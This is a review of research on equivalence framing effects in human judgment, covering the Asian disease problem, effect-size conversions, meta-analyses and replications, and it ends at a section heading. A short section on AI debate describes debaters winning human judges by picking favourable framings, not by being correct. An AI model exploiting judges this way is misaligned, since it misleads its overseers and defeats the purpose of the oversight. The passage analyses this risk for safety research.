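# Equivalence framing effects in human judgment and how well they replicate

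## What equivalence framing is and how its size is measured

Ground beef that is 80% lean is also 20% fat. An equivalence framing effect occurs when people judge something differently depending on which of two equivalent descriptions they read, as when shoppers rate the beef more highly under the "lean" label. Psychologists have studied these effects since the early 1980s. Economists and philosophers also took an interest, because the effects bear on whether people have settled preferences at all.

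Description invariance is the principle that a judgment should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person receives. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, quotes the version that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave in 1986: "Different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." Classical decision theory requires this because it attaches value to outcomes, which are the same under either description. The theory allows people to prefer a sure thing or a gamble, but not to switch when only the wording changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, 72% of one group chose a disease programme under which 200 of 600 people "will be saved" over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Only 22% of another group chose that programme when told that 400 "will die".

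The political scientist James Druckman argues in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001) that if most citizens prefer policy A under one wording and policy B under another, an official who wants to follow public opinion has no consistent preference to follow.

### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Much of the research on "framing" concerns emphasis framing, in which two messages stress different considerations about an issue and so are not logically equivalent. One of Druckman's examples is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Another is spending on the poor, which can be presented as a chance for poor people to get ahead or as higher taxes for everyone else. Someone who changes their mind between two such messages may be responding sensibly to a point they had overlooked. It is much harder to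 justify preferring an economic programme with 95% employment to one with 5% unemployment.

Readers of this literature need to distinguish equivalence framing from emphasis framing, because emphasis studies outnumber equivalence studies. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis frames and about 20% used equivalence frames.

Some cases are borderline. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman would count such survey results as equivalence framing if the researcher can show that the two wordings are equivalent. That is hard to show, and "forbid" arguably suggests a harsher act than "not allow". He considers question-order effects closer to emphasis framing. In one classic survey, 36% of Americans would admit Communist reporters to the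 country, against 73% of those first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question introduced a new consideration, even-handedness.

Equivalence framing itself comes in several forms. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, blamed the mixed results of earlier work on researchers who used one term for different manipulations, and they proposed three types:

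- Risky-choice framing words the outcomes of a sure option and a risky option as gains or as losses, and it affects people's willingness to take the risk.
- Attribute framing describes one property of a thing by its positive or its negative share, and it affects how people evaluate the thing.
- Goal framing urges an action by the benefits of taking it or by the costs of not taking it, and it affects how persuasive the message is.

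### From percentages to Cohen's d

When an experiment offers two options, the simplest measure of the framing effect is the difference between the percentages of people who choose the same option under each wording, which was 50 percentage points in the 1981 case. Some researchers also require the majority preference to reverse. Kühberger gives a made-up experiment in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option when it is worded as a gain and 3 of 30 choose it when it is worded as a loss. The two groups differ significantly, but most people in both prefer the gamble, so the majority preference does not reverse. Under description invariance, the two groups should choose the sure option equally often, so the difference in percentages is the right thing to test.

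Many framing studies collect ratings on a scale and not choices. To compare the two kinds of study, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. For ratings the calculation is direct: subtract one group's mean from the other's and divide by the standard deviation. Choices need a conversion, and a common one is

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

The odds of an answer are the share who give it divided by the share who do not. In the 1981 experiment, the odds of choosing the sure programme were 72/28, or about 2.57, under "saved" and 22/78, or about 0.28, under "die". Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 9.1. Multiplying its natural logarithm (about 2.21) by √3/π (about 0.55) gives a d of about 1.2.

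The constant comes from a model in which each person has some underlying leaning toward the sure option and chooses it when the leaning passes a threshold. If the leanings follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the logarithm of the odds ratio is the distance between the two groups' averages. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of π/√3, so dividing the distance by π/√3 converts it to the units of d.

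Most effects in this field are far smaller than a d of 1.2. When the share choosing an option averages about 50% across the two wordings, a d of 0.6 means that roughly 63% choose it under one wording and 37% under the other, and a d of 0.22 means roughly 55% against 45%. These percentages don't apply when the average is far from 50%. If only 5% choose an option under one wording, a d of 0.6 raises the figure to about 13.5%, a gap of less than 9 points. According to the documentation of *OR_to_d*, an R function for this conversion, the formula ignores base rates. The documentation also cites a simulation study in which the method performed adequately but worse than other methods.

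Papers also use different conversions. Kühberger converts a d of 0.60 into a correlation of 0.28 and then into 36% against 64%, close but not identical to the figures above. Other papers report Cohen's h, which compares two percentages after an arcsine transformation and can differ from d when the percentages are extreme or lopsided. For 72% against 22%, h is about 1.05 and d is about 1.2. When the effect sizes in two papers differ by 0.1 or 0.2, the conversion may be the reason, so it makes sense to compare the raw percentages before looking for a psychological explanation.

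### How many people a wording moves

The 72% and the 22% come from different groups, and nobody knows what the members of one group would have chosen under the other wording. The gap of 50 points therefore does not establish that the wording changed the minds of exactly half the people.

*Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) sets out what a large randomized experiment with a yes-or-no outcome can establish about individuals. Its medical terms carry over easily to framing. Some people would choose the sure programme under both wordings, and some under neither. The choice depends on the wording for the rest, who would choose it only under "saved" or only under "die". If p1 and p2 are the observed shares choosing the sure programme under each wording, and t is the unknown share who would choose it under both, then the share whose choice depends on the wording is (p1 − t)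 + (p2 − t). Since t is at most the smaller of p1 and p2, and at least the larger of 0 and p1 + p2 − 1, this share lies between |p1 − p2| and the smaller of p1 + p2 and 2 − p1 − p2.

With 72% choosing the sure programme in one frame and 22% in the other, the share of people whose choice depends on the frame could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. At the bottom of the range, 22% always choose the sure programme, 28% always gamble, and the remaining 50% switch in the expected direction. At the top, 72% choose the sure programme only when it "saves" people, 22% choose it only when people "die", and 6% answer consistently. The top case is hard to believe because more than a fifth of people would have to switch in the opposite direction, but the percentages alone do not rule it out.

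The economists Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that if a frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction, the gap between the two percentages equals the share of people moved. They count default settings as frames. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do so when they must opt out. If the default moves people in only one direction, 40% would always share their data, 35% never would, and the default decides for the other 25%. Goldin and Reck also note that without this assumption, when the two percentages add up to 100, as 63% and 37% do, the data are consistent with the frame having moved everyone.

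| Choose the sure option under each wording | Gap in points | d | h | Share whose choice depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% and 22% | 50 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 50% to 94% |
| 63% and 37% | 26 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 26% to 100% |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 10% to 100% |
| 33% and 10% | 23 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 23% to 43% |

The gap is therefore best read as a minimum. Kühberger rounds the 1981 figures to 75% and says that these participants showed the effect while the remaining quarter did not. This is wrong, because some of the people who chose the sure programme under "saved" would also have chosen it under "die", and they cannot be identified from a single answer each.

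### Designs, replications and pooled results

The 1981 experiment had a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one wording and the researcher compares the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large enough difference in answers must come from the wording. Participants also see no second version that might prompt them to make their answers match.

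In a within-subjects design, each participant answers both versions, so the researcher can count the people who switch. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) did this with 102 people, in two sessions a week apart, for all three types of framing. However, the first answer can influence the second, and Goldin and Reck mention that the order in which people see the frames may affect what they choose. A within-subjects count is therefore an imperfect measure of the share of people whose choice depends on the frame, which a between-subjects study does not determine.

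A direct replication repeats an earlier experiment with the same materials and procedure on new participants. Such studies used to be rare in psychology. One of the best known is the "Many Labs" project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, which tested 13 effects on 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently. Because the project reported every sample whatever the outcome, selective publication does not bias its averages.

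A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. The accuracy of the average depends on the studies included. Publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often, makes the average too high because weak and null results that were never published are left out.

Trim-and-fill attempts to correct for suppressed studies. It plots each study's effect against its precision, where small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If the plot is lopsided, the method removes the unmatched studies, re-estimates the centre, and then restores those studies along with invented mirror images of them. The corrected figure is rough, because small studies may differ from large ones for reasons other than suppression.

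P-curve examines the p-values of significant results only, where a p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme if there were no effect. Without a real effect or selective reporting, p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 should be as common as those below 0.01, whereas a real effect makes values near zero more common. Simonsohn (2025), who helped develop the tool, says in *P-curve works in practice* that its purpose is to rule out selective reporting as the sole explanation for a set of findings. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) recommend against using it at all. In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, they show that its tests lack the properties users ascribe to them and fail basic requirements, including monotonicity, which roughly means that stronger evidence should never count for less. Simonsohn largely accepts the mathematics but denies that it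 matters in practice. While this dispute remains unresolved, a large direct replication is better evidence for a framing effect than a favourable p-curve.

### AI debate

Whether wording changes people's verdicts matters for AI safety, because one proposal for supervising AI systems relies on human judges. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced AI debate, in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who wins. Each system is trained to win. The hope that this will let people supervise systems that know more than they do depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues worried that judges might simply favour what they already believe. Framing raises a different worry, because a debater who says that 400 of 600 people will die, rather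 than that 200 will be saved, has told no lie for its opponent to refute. Debaters would often have such a choice, since most political issues involve some quantity that can be presented in equivalent ways, according to the reference chapter *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. If judges' verdicts shift with the wording, training will reward debaters for finding the wording that wins, whichever answer is correct.

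## The Asian disease problem and its replications

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia during class. One problem asked the students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an "unusual Asian disease" with an expected toll of 600 deaths. They had to choose between two programmes for fighting it, treating the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. A group of 152 students saw these options:

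- Programme A: 200 people will be saved. (72% chose it.)
- Programme B: a 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, and a 2/3 probability that none will be. (28%)

Another 155 students read the same story with these options:

- Programme C: 400 people will die. (22%)
- Programme D: a 1/3 probability that nobody will die, and a 2/3 probability that all 600 will. (78%)

Programmes A and C are the same policy, and so are B and D. A third of 600 is 200, so all four have the same expected number of survivors. Tversky and Kahneman used prospect theory to explain the difference between the groups, according to which people tend to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and accept it when they look like losses. They reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians but gave no percentages for those groups.

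With about 150 students in each group, the 50-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 60 points. Tversky and Kahneman described the problems in their paper as "selected illustrations" of preference reversals. Researchers who select their clearest demonstrations will tend to pick ones in which chance enlarged the effect, so later experiments might well find a smaller one.

### Meta-analyses from 1998 to 2018

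Some early experiments found no effect. Heilman and Miclea list failures to replicate by Fagley and Miller (1987), Takemura (1992, 1993) and Mandel (2001). Other experiments found that people shifted towards more risk when avoiding losses, but the majority preference did not reverse. Peters and Levin (2008) nevertheless call this shift one of the most solid findings in research on judgment and decision making.

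In 1998, Kühberger pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers on framing, with nearly 30,000 participants. The average effect, weighted by sample size, was d = 0.31. That corresponds to about 57% in one frame against 43% in the other, a much smaller gap than in 1981.

However, the average covers many kinds of experiments. Some used the disease story, and others used gambling, business or social problems. Some asked participants for a choice and others for a rating. The experiments also differed in how they conveyed the risk, how many risky events they included, and whether each participant saw one wording or both. Most of these features changed the size of the effect, but none eliminated it. In 1999, Kühberger and his colleagues limited a second meta-analysis to more than 40 studies with tasks like the disease problem. In those studies, 63% of participants chose the sure option under the gain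 wording and 41% under the loss wording, a gap of 22 points, or a d of about 0.49.

Neither meta-analysis corrected for publication bias. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) therefore reanalyzed the 1998 data using p-curve, which can estimate effect sizes, and got a corrected d of 0.52. They found no sign of intense p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant), and their new meta-analysis of experiments published in 2016 gave a d of 0.56. They concluded that there was no replicability crisis in this area.

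Correcting for publication bias should lower an average, but this correction raised it from 0.31 to 0.52. The two numbers measure different things, which explains the increase better than Kühberger's conclusion that framing research has no publication bias. The 1998 figure averages all the studies, whereas p-curve estimates the average effect among the studies that reached significance, as Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) explains in a discussion of such methods. When true effects differ between studies, those with larger effects reach significance more often. *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* (van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) shows that p-curve therefore overestimates the overall effect when the true effects vary moderately or more.

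An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose half of all framing experiments use a task with a true d of 0.6, the other half use a task with no effect, and every experiment has 50 people per group. The true average is 0.3. About 85% of the experiments with a real effect will reach significance in the expected direction, against 2.5% of the others. Almost all the significant results therefore come from the task with a real effect, and their average true effect is about 0.58. P-curve would estimate about 0.58 even if journals had published every experiment.

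Real framing tasks vary in this way. Steiger and Kühberger's estimates for different versions of the task range from 0.16 to 0.91, or from about 54% against 46% to about 70% against 30%. Their re-analysis is evidence that selective reporting does not explain all of the literature's findings, though p-curve's statistical properties are disputed. It does not show that the average framing effect is as large as 0.52, and it cannot rule out publication bias.

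### Many Labs

*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the report of the Many Labs project, gives better evidence on the effect's size. The project included the disease problem among its 13 effects and collected 36 samples, 27 in laboratories and 9 online. Twenty-five samples came from the United States and 11 from other countries. Each team had to recruit at least 80 people, and one recruited 79. Participants answered on a computer, in one of seven languages, and saw nearly all the experiments in random order. The organisers dropped the word "Asian" and replaced "the United States" with the participants' own country, but otherwise left the problem unchanged.

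The disease problem received 6,271 usable answers. The effect size was d = 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), and the median across samples was d = 0.58. The effect was significant in the expected direction in 31 of the 36 samples (86%), and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The five nonsignificant results are unsurprising, since a sample of 80 people has only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

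For the original experiment, Klein (2014) and his co-authors calculated a d of 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.37. The replication effect is 53% as large, and the two intervals do not come close to overlapping. The log-odds formula gives about 1.22 for the same 1981 percentages, so it matters here which conversion the project used. Its published figures fit a conversion through the chi-square statistic:

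r = √(χ²/N) = √(516.41/6,271) ≈ 0.287

d = 2r/√(1 − r²) ≈ 0.60

When the two groups are equal in size, the gap between their percentages can be no larger than r. If between 35% and 65% of all participants chose the sure programme, the gap was 27 to 29 points, so the replication effect in raw percentages is again a little over half of the original 50 points.

The effect hardly differed from one sample to the next. Cochran's Q, a measure of the spread between samples, was 37.01 (p = 0.37), close to the average of 35 expected if the true effect were the same in all 36 samples. American and foreign samples did not differ significantly (p = 0.76), nor did laboratory and online samples (p = 0.29). Whether participants saw the disease problem early or late in the session also made no difference. However, the samples came mostly from relatively Western, educated and rich populations, so this does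 not show that the effect is the same in every culture.

A wording effect can be larger in a replication than in the original study. In the 1941 survey experiment, 62% of Americans asked about allowing speeches against democracy would not allow them, while 46% of those asked about forbidding them would forbid them (d = 0.65). Many Labs found a d of 1.96 for the same question. Unlike the effect in the disease problem, this one varied a good deal between samples and differed between American and foreign samples.

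### The discount problem in Many Labs 2

A second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples. It used a shopping problem from the 1981 paper (Problem 10), not the Asian disease problem, although people often cite it as another replication of the latter.

In the original Problem 10, people imagined buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total. The salesman tells them that the calculator is $5 cheaper at another branch, 20 minutes' drive away. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% of 93 respondents said they would make the trip. When the prices were swapped, 29% of 88 did. Klein and colleagues changed the items to a ceramic vase and a wall hanging and updated the prices. Of 7,228 participants, 49% said they would make the trip for the discount on the cheap item and 32% for the discount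 on the costly one. The effect size was d = 0.40, less than half the original but well above the median of 0.15 across the project's replications.

The Many Labs 2 framing experiment is easy to mistake for a replication of the disease problem, because the report heads it "Effect of framing on decision making" and cites the 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, files replications by paper and lists four successful ones for the 1981 paper, but only two of them repeated the disease problem. The other two are Many Labs 2 and a study of how people value information that is of no practical use to them.

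In the discount problem, the discounted item costs $15 in one version and $125 in the other. The two versions therefore describe different situations, so the problem is not strictly a test of equivalence framing, which compares responses to two descriptions of the same facts. Someone who cared only about the total bill and the saving would answer both versions the same way, so the result is still evidence about how people think about prices.

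### Replications during COVID-19

After the COVID-19 pandemic made the disease problem realistic in 2020, several research teams repeated it. In the largest of these studies, Im and Chen (2022) analyzed responses to a version of the problem in an international COVID-19 survey, using answers from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. Kühberger reports an effect size of h = 0.612 (95% CI 0.568 to 0.656) for this study. In an experiment, Otterbring and colleagues (2021) found the effect whether the disease was real or hypothetical.

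*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports the clearest failure to replicate. The experiment was part of a large American election survey in September and October 2020. Gaines expected people living through a pandemic to take the choice more seriously than the students of 1981 had. His 1,000 respondents imagined they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy and that ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They chose between two ways of loosening the restrictions more slowly. Some read about lives saved and others about deaths, with the numbers and probabilities from the original problem. A third group read about both.

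The share choosing the certain option was only about 5 points higher under the "saved" wording than under the "deaths" wording, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The p-value implies a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 13 points. The whole interval is far below the gap in Many Labs, so a small sample does not explain the result. Gaines also calculated a Bayes factor of 0.33, meaning that his data were about three times as likely with no framing effect as under the alternative he specified. Oddly, respondents who read both descriptions chose the certain option more often than those who read either one alone.

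One possible cause is a change in the gain wording. In 1981 the sure programme saved "200 people", whereas in Gaines's version it saved "200 of those 600 people". He writes that this accidentally made it easier to see that the options had equal expected values. It may also have reminded respondents of the other 400, which matters if the effect depends on the original wording leaving them out. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, a recent replication, suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on such omissions. Gaines doubts that the change is the main explanation, because the largest departure from the 1981 results was in the "deaths" group, whose wording did not include the change.

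The sample did not support Gaines's own idea that people who take the problem seriously are less open to framing. Respondents whose friends, family or colleagues had had COVID-19 answered almost exactly as the others did. Half the sample also answered a question about deaths. The gap between the frames was about 20 points (66% against 46%) among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of the disease, and about 6 points (54% against 48%) among the 353 who did not. It was also wider among people who were losing sleep over the pandemic (14 points) than among those who were not (−3 points). These subgroups are small and their gaps are not significant, but the differences are in the opposite direction from the one Gaines expected. The idea that expertise protects people from framing also has little support. Gaines cites Kahneman's recollection that Tversky had found the effect among public-health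 officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned of their inconsistency.

Gaines compared his result with 11 other estimates from six articles reporting pandemic replications. None was as large as the original effect, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, so his result is the unusual one. Naming COVID-19 rather than describing a generic disease made little difference. Effects may have been larger early in the pandemic than later, but the one study with two widely separated waves found no change. The comparison omits experiments that did not offer a choice between two options, such as the one in Sanders and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Loss Aversion Fails to Replicate in the Coronavirus Pandemic*.

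In his comparison with Many Labs, Gaines mistakenly writes that the project's confidence interval spans 53% to 67% of the original effect. Those figures are the d values of 0.53 and 0.67, which are 47% and 59% of the original 1.13.

### Changing the problem itself

Many Labs used the same text in 36 places, which is a good test of whether the effect depends on the place, but not of whether it depends on the text. Monin and Oppenheimer (2014) raised this limitation in a comment on the project, even though it had replicated one of their own effects. The 1981 problem has one story, one set of numbers and one pair of probabilities, any of which might contribute to the result.

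*Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues, 2022) reports three metastudies of the framing effect, with 2,338 participants in total. A metastudy consists of many tiny experiments, each using a different combination of features from a large set of possibilities. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the effect without running a full-sized experiment for every combination.

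Kühberger describes one replication that varied many features of the problem. The outcomes at stake were human lives, animals, crops or money, in amounts from a tenth of the base figure to ten times that figure. The probability took 13 values and appeared as a fraction, as a percentage or in words. The order of the two options and their layout on the page also varied. The domain, probability, probability format, order and layout alone allow 4 × 13 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 624 combinations. In some versions the options had unequal expected values, and in others a slightly risky option replaced the certain one.

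The framing effect held up across nearly all of these changes, with an average gap of about 26 points. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the details of the disease story. It is also close to most of the other large estimates when all of them are expressed in percentage points:

| Source | Participants | Reported effect | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 307 | 72% and 22% | 50 |
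| Kühberger, disease-like tasks, 1999 | More than 40 studies | 63% and 41% | 22 |
| *Investigating Variation in Replicability* | 6,271 | d = 0.60 | 27 to 29 |
| Im and Chen, 49 countries | More than 100,000 | h = 0.612 | About 30 |
| Gaines | 1,000 in three groups | Not significant | About 5 |
| DeKay and colleagues | 2,338 in three metastudies | Percentage points | About 26 |

The conversions for Many Labs and for Im and Chen assume that roughly half of participants chose the sure option. A new experiment with the standard wording will therefore probably find a gap of 20 to 30 points, about half of what the 1981 paper reported. This is similar in size to the average d of 0.50 that McDonald and co-authors (2021) found for positive and negative wordings in moral judgment. Gaines's result suggests that some modest rewordings may produce gaps well below this range.

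In the metastudies, the framing effect was up to twice as large when the researchers replaced the certain option with a slightly risky one, although prospect theory predicts a smaller effect. The usual description of the problem as a contrast between certainty and a gamble therefore overstates the importance of certainty.

The size of the effect also depends on the probabilities. DeKay and colleagues noticed an inverted-U pattern, in which the effect was largest at moderate probabilities and smaller near 0 and 1. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* (DeKay and Garge, 2023) found the pattern again in a preregistered online experiment with 807 people and in a combined analysis of 2,518 participants.

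The framing effect was significantly smaller at extreme probabilities but still sizeable. With 600 lives at stake and options of equal expected value, a probability of 0.99 gives people a choice between saving 594 for certain and a 99% chance of saving all 600. At 0.01, they choose between saving 6 for certain and a 1% chance of saving all 600. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, predicts that the effect reverses at low probabilities, but Kühberger's 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal. DeKay and Garge compared five theories against seven features of their data, and none accounted for all seven.

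Almost every replication of the disease problem has used the original probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Among the pandemic studies that Gaines compared, the only exception used nearly the same values, 0.35 and 0.65. A gap of 20 to 30 points is therefore an estimate for moderate probabilities, where the effect is largest. Choices that involve a very likely or very unlikely outcome should show a smaller effect.

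## The disease problem with fully described options

The disease problem counts as equivalence framing only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" state the same facts. But the first sentence omits what happens to the other 400 people, and the second omits what happens to the other 200. Only the gamble is fully described, with both possible outcomes and their probabilities. Readers who fill in the missing outcomes differently in the two versions are choosing between different programmes, so different choices don't violate description invariance.

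Researchers have tested this possibility by completing the description of the certain option, cutting parts of the gamble's description, and adding words such as "exactly". These experiments also help distinguish between the main explanations of the effect, which make different predictions about which words should matter.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory values outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" leads readers to use 600 deaths as the reference point, so every survivor is a gain. "Die" leads them to use no deaths, so every death is a loss. Let v(x) be the value of a change of x lives from the reference point, with v(0) = 0.

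Kühberger works through the comparison for each wording. Under the gain wording, the certain programme is worth v(200) and the gamble is worth ⅓v(600) + ⅔v(0), which is just ⅓v(600). The theory assumes that the value of gains grows more and more slowly, so the first 200 lives saved add more value than the next 200. They are therefore worth more than a third of the value of saving all 600:

v(200) > ⅓v(600)

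Under the loss wording, the certain programme is worth v(−400) and the gamble is worth ⅔v(−600). The pain of losses also grows more and more slowly, so 400 deaths are more than two thirds as bad as 600. Since both values are negative,

v(−400) < ⅔v(−600)

and the gamble looks less bad. For illustration, suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. The certain programme then scores 14.1 against 8.2 for the gamble under the gain wording, and −20 against −16.3 under the loss wording.

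Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more than equal gains, but this loss aversion does not produce the framing effect. Doubling the weight of losses gives −40 for the sure option and −32.7 for the gamble, so the gamble still has the higher value. The full theory replaces probabilities with decision weights. People give a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths less weight than 2/3, which makes the gamble look even better.

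The zero outcomes ("no people will be saved" and "nobody will die") add nothing to either sum, so under prospect theory, deleting them should not change the framing effect.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

In the fuzzy-trace theory of psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, the zero outcomes are essential to the framing effect. According to the theory, people decide based on the gist of the options rather than the exact numbers. They start with the crudest categories, such as "some" and "none", and make finer distinctions only when those categories don't separate the options.

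Under the gain wording, the gist of the certain programme is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the gamble is that some will be saved or none will. Only the gamble includes the possibility that nobody is saved, which counts against it. Under the loss wording, the certain programme means that some people will die, and the gamble means that some will die or none will. The possibility that nobody dies now counts in the gamble's favour.

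If an experimenter deletes the zero outcomes, both options reduce to "some saved" under one wording and "some die" under the other, and the framing effect should disappear. If the experimenter keeps only the zero outcomes, the choice is directly between "some" and "none", and the effect should grow.

### Removing parts of the gamble

Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people from the United States, Germany and other parts of Europe. Each participant made four choices about environmental problems. In one, a disease threatened 12 species of fish in a lake. The certain option was described either as 4 species surviving or as 8 dying. Some participants read a full description of the gamble, some read it without the zero outcome, and others read only the zero outcome, such as "a 2/3 probability that none of the 12 fish species will survive".

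In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,119 Chinese participants, using translations of the original materials. The table gives the share of choices for the certain option under the gain and loss wordings.

| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 70% and 39% | 56% and 35% |
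| Zero outcome removed | 48% and 52% | 43% and 46% |
| Only the zero outcome | 77% and 22% | 69% and 24% |

Both studies found the usual effect with the full gamble, no significant effect without the zero outcome, and a much larger effect with the zero outcome alone. These results are strong evidence against the standard prospect-theory explanation, which implies that removing the zero outcome should change nothing.

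Zhou and colleagues then varied the numbers in a problem about sick children and found the same pattern when the gamble's probability of success was 25%, 47% or 72%. In another experiment, 906 people chose between saving 10 children for certain and a 25% chance of saving all the children at risk, who numbered 32, 40 or 48. The gamble would save 8, 10 or 12 children on average, but this had no significant effect on how often people took it. Each participant saw all three versions, so they could notice the difference. People calculating expected values should have gambled more often when the gamble would save more children on average, so this result also favours an explanation based on gist.

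The main result has another possible explanation, however. The zero outcome is bad news under the gain wording ("none will survive") and good news under the loss wording ("none will die"), so deleting it makes the gamble sound better under the gain wording and worse under the loss wording. The framing effect may disappear because these two changes cancel it, rather than because readers can no longer compare "some" with "none". To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to give readers the same good and bad news under both wordings.

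### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel proposed a simpler explanation, which makes many of the choices reasonable. In everyday English, people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. Someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may well have $25. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the certain programme could save anywhere from 200 to 600 people. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the same programme could save anywhere from none to 200. The gamble saves 200 on average under either wording. Preferring the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second is then a sensible way to save more lives.

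Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls the usual argument that the two frames are equivalent "proof by arithmetic". Subtracting the 200 people saved from 600 gives 400 deaths only if the 200 is exact. He cites three experiments he published in 2014. In the first, the same people answered both versions of the disease problem, with either "exactly" or "at least" before the numbers in the certain option. The second gave each participant only one version, set in a war-torn region where 600 people were in danger, and added a condition with neither modifier. Framing effects were large with "at least" and not significant with "exactly".

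In the third experiment, Mandel asked participants how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of those who had read the usual incomplete description, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Only those who answered "at least" showed a framing effect. Other participants read a complete description, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Of these, 24% answered "at least" and 59% "exactly", and the wording had no significant effect on their choices.

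The reason given for a number also affects how readers interpret it. When the disease problem included the explanation that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% of those who read the gain wording took "200" as a maximum. An earlier study by Jou and colleagues found no framing effect on choices when the problem included this explanation.

The evidence from "exactly" is weak. In *“Exactly”* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson re-examined Mandel's second experiment. With the ordinary wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the certain option under "saved" and 26% under "die", compared with 59% and 43% when "exactly" was added. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per group, a drop of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.293). Finding a significant effect in one condition but not in another does not show that the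 conditions differ.

Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly" (p < 0.001). They also mention that their colleague Uri Simonsohn ran the problem with "exactly" in his classes every year. Across two years of classes, with 250 students, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die. This 38-point gap is larger than the one Many Labs found with the ordinary wording. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a separate reply.

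Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, Claus and Walch (2024) put *genau*, the German word for "exactly", before the numbers in both the certain option and the gamble. Fifty-two students answered both versions, with other tasks in between. They chose the certain option 52% of the time under the gain wording and 35% under the loss wording, a significant difference.

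Claus and Walch also doubt Mandel's evidence about how people understood the numbers. Mandel asked participants about this immediately after they chose, so some may have answered "at least" to justify their choice. In an earlier experiment, Claus put distracting tasks between the choice and the question, and 79% of participants reported an exact reading. These participants also showed a framing effect.

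A second experiment by Claus and Walch used the German phrases for "up to" and "at most". Both set a maximum, so a theory about minimums and maximums should predict the same result for both, but "up to" produced the standard framing effect and "at most" reversed it. "At most 200 people will be saved" draws attention to those who will not be saved, whereas "up to 200" does not. This suggests that how good or bad a description sounds matters more than the range of numbers it allows.

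Even if some readers take "200" to mean "at least 200", their choices are not necessarily rational. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, argues that this reading justifies the choice only if the sentence means that in context. Otherwise, the reader has misunderstood the language rather than the risk. The 1981 problem presented the consequences as exact scientific estimates, which makes "at least" hard to defend there. Fisher also notes that people who see both versions usually accept that they are equivalent. "At least" readings may add to the framing effect in some experiments, but the effect does not depend on them.

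### Matching the good and bad news

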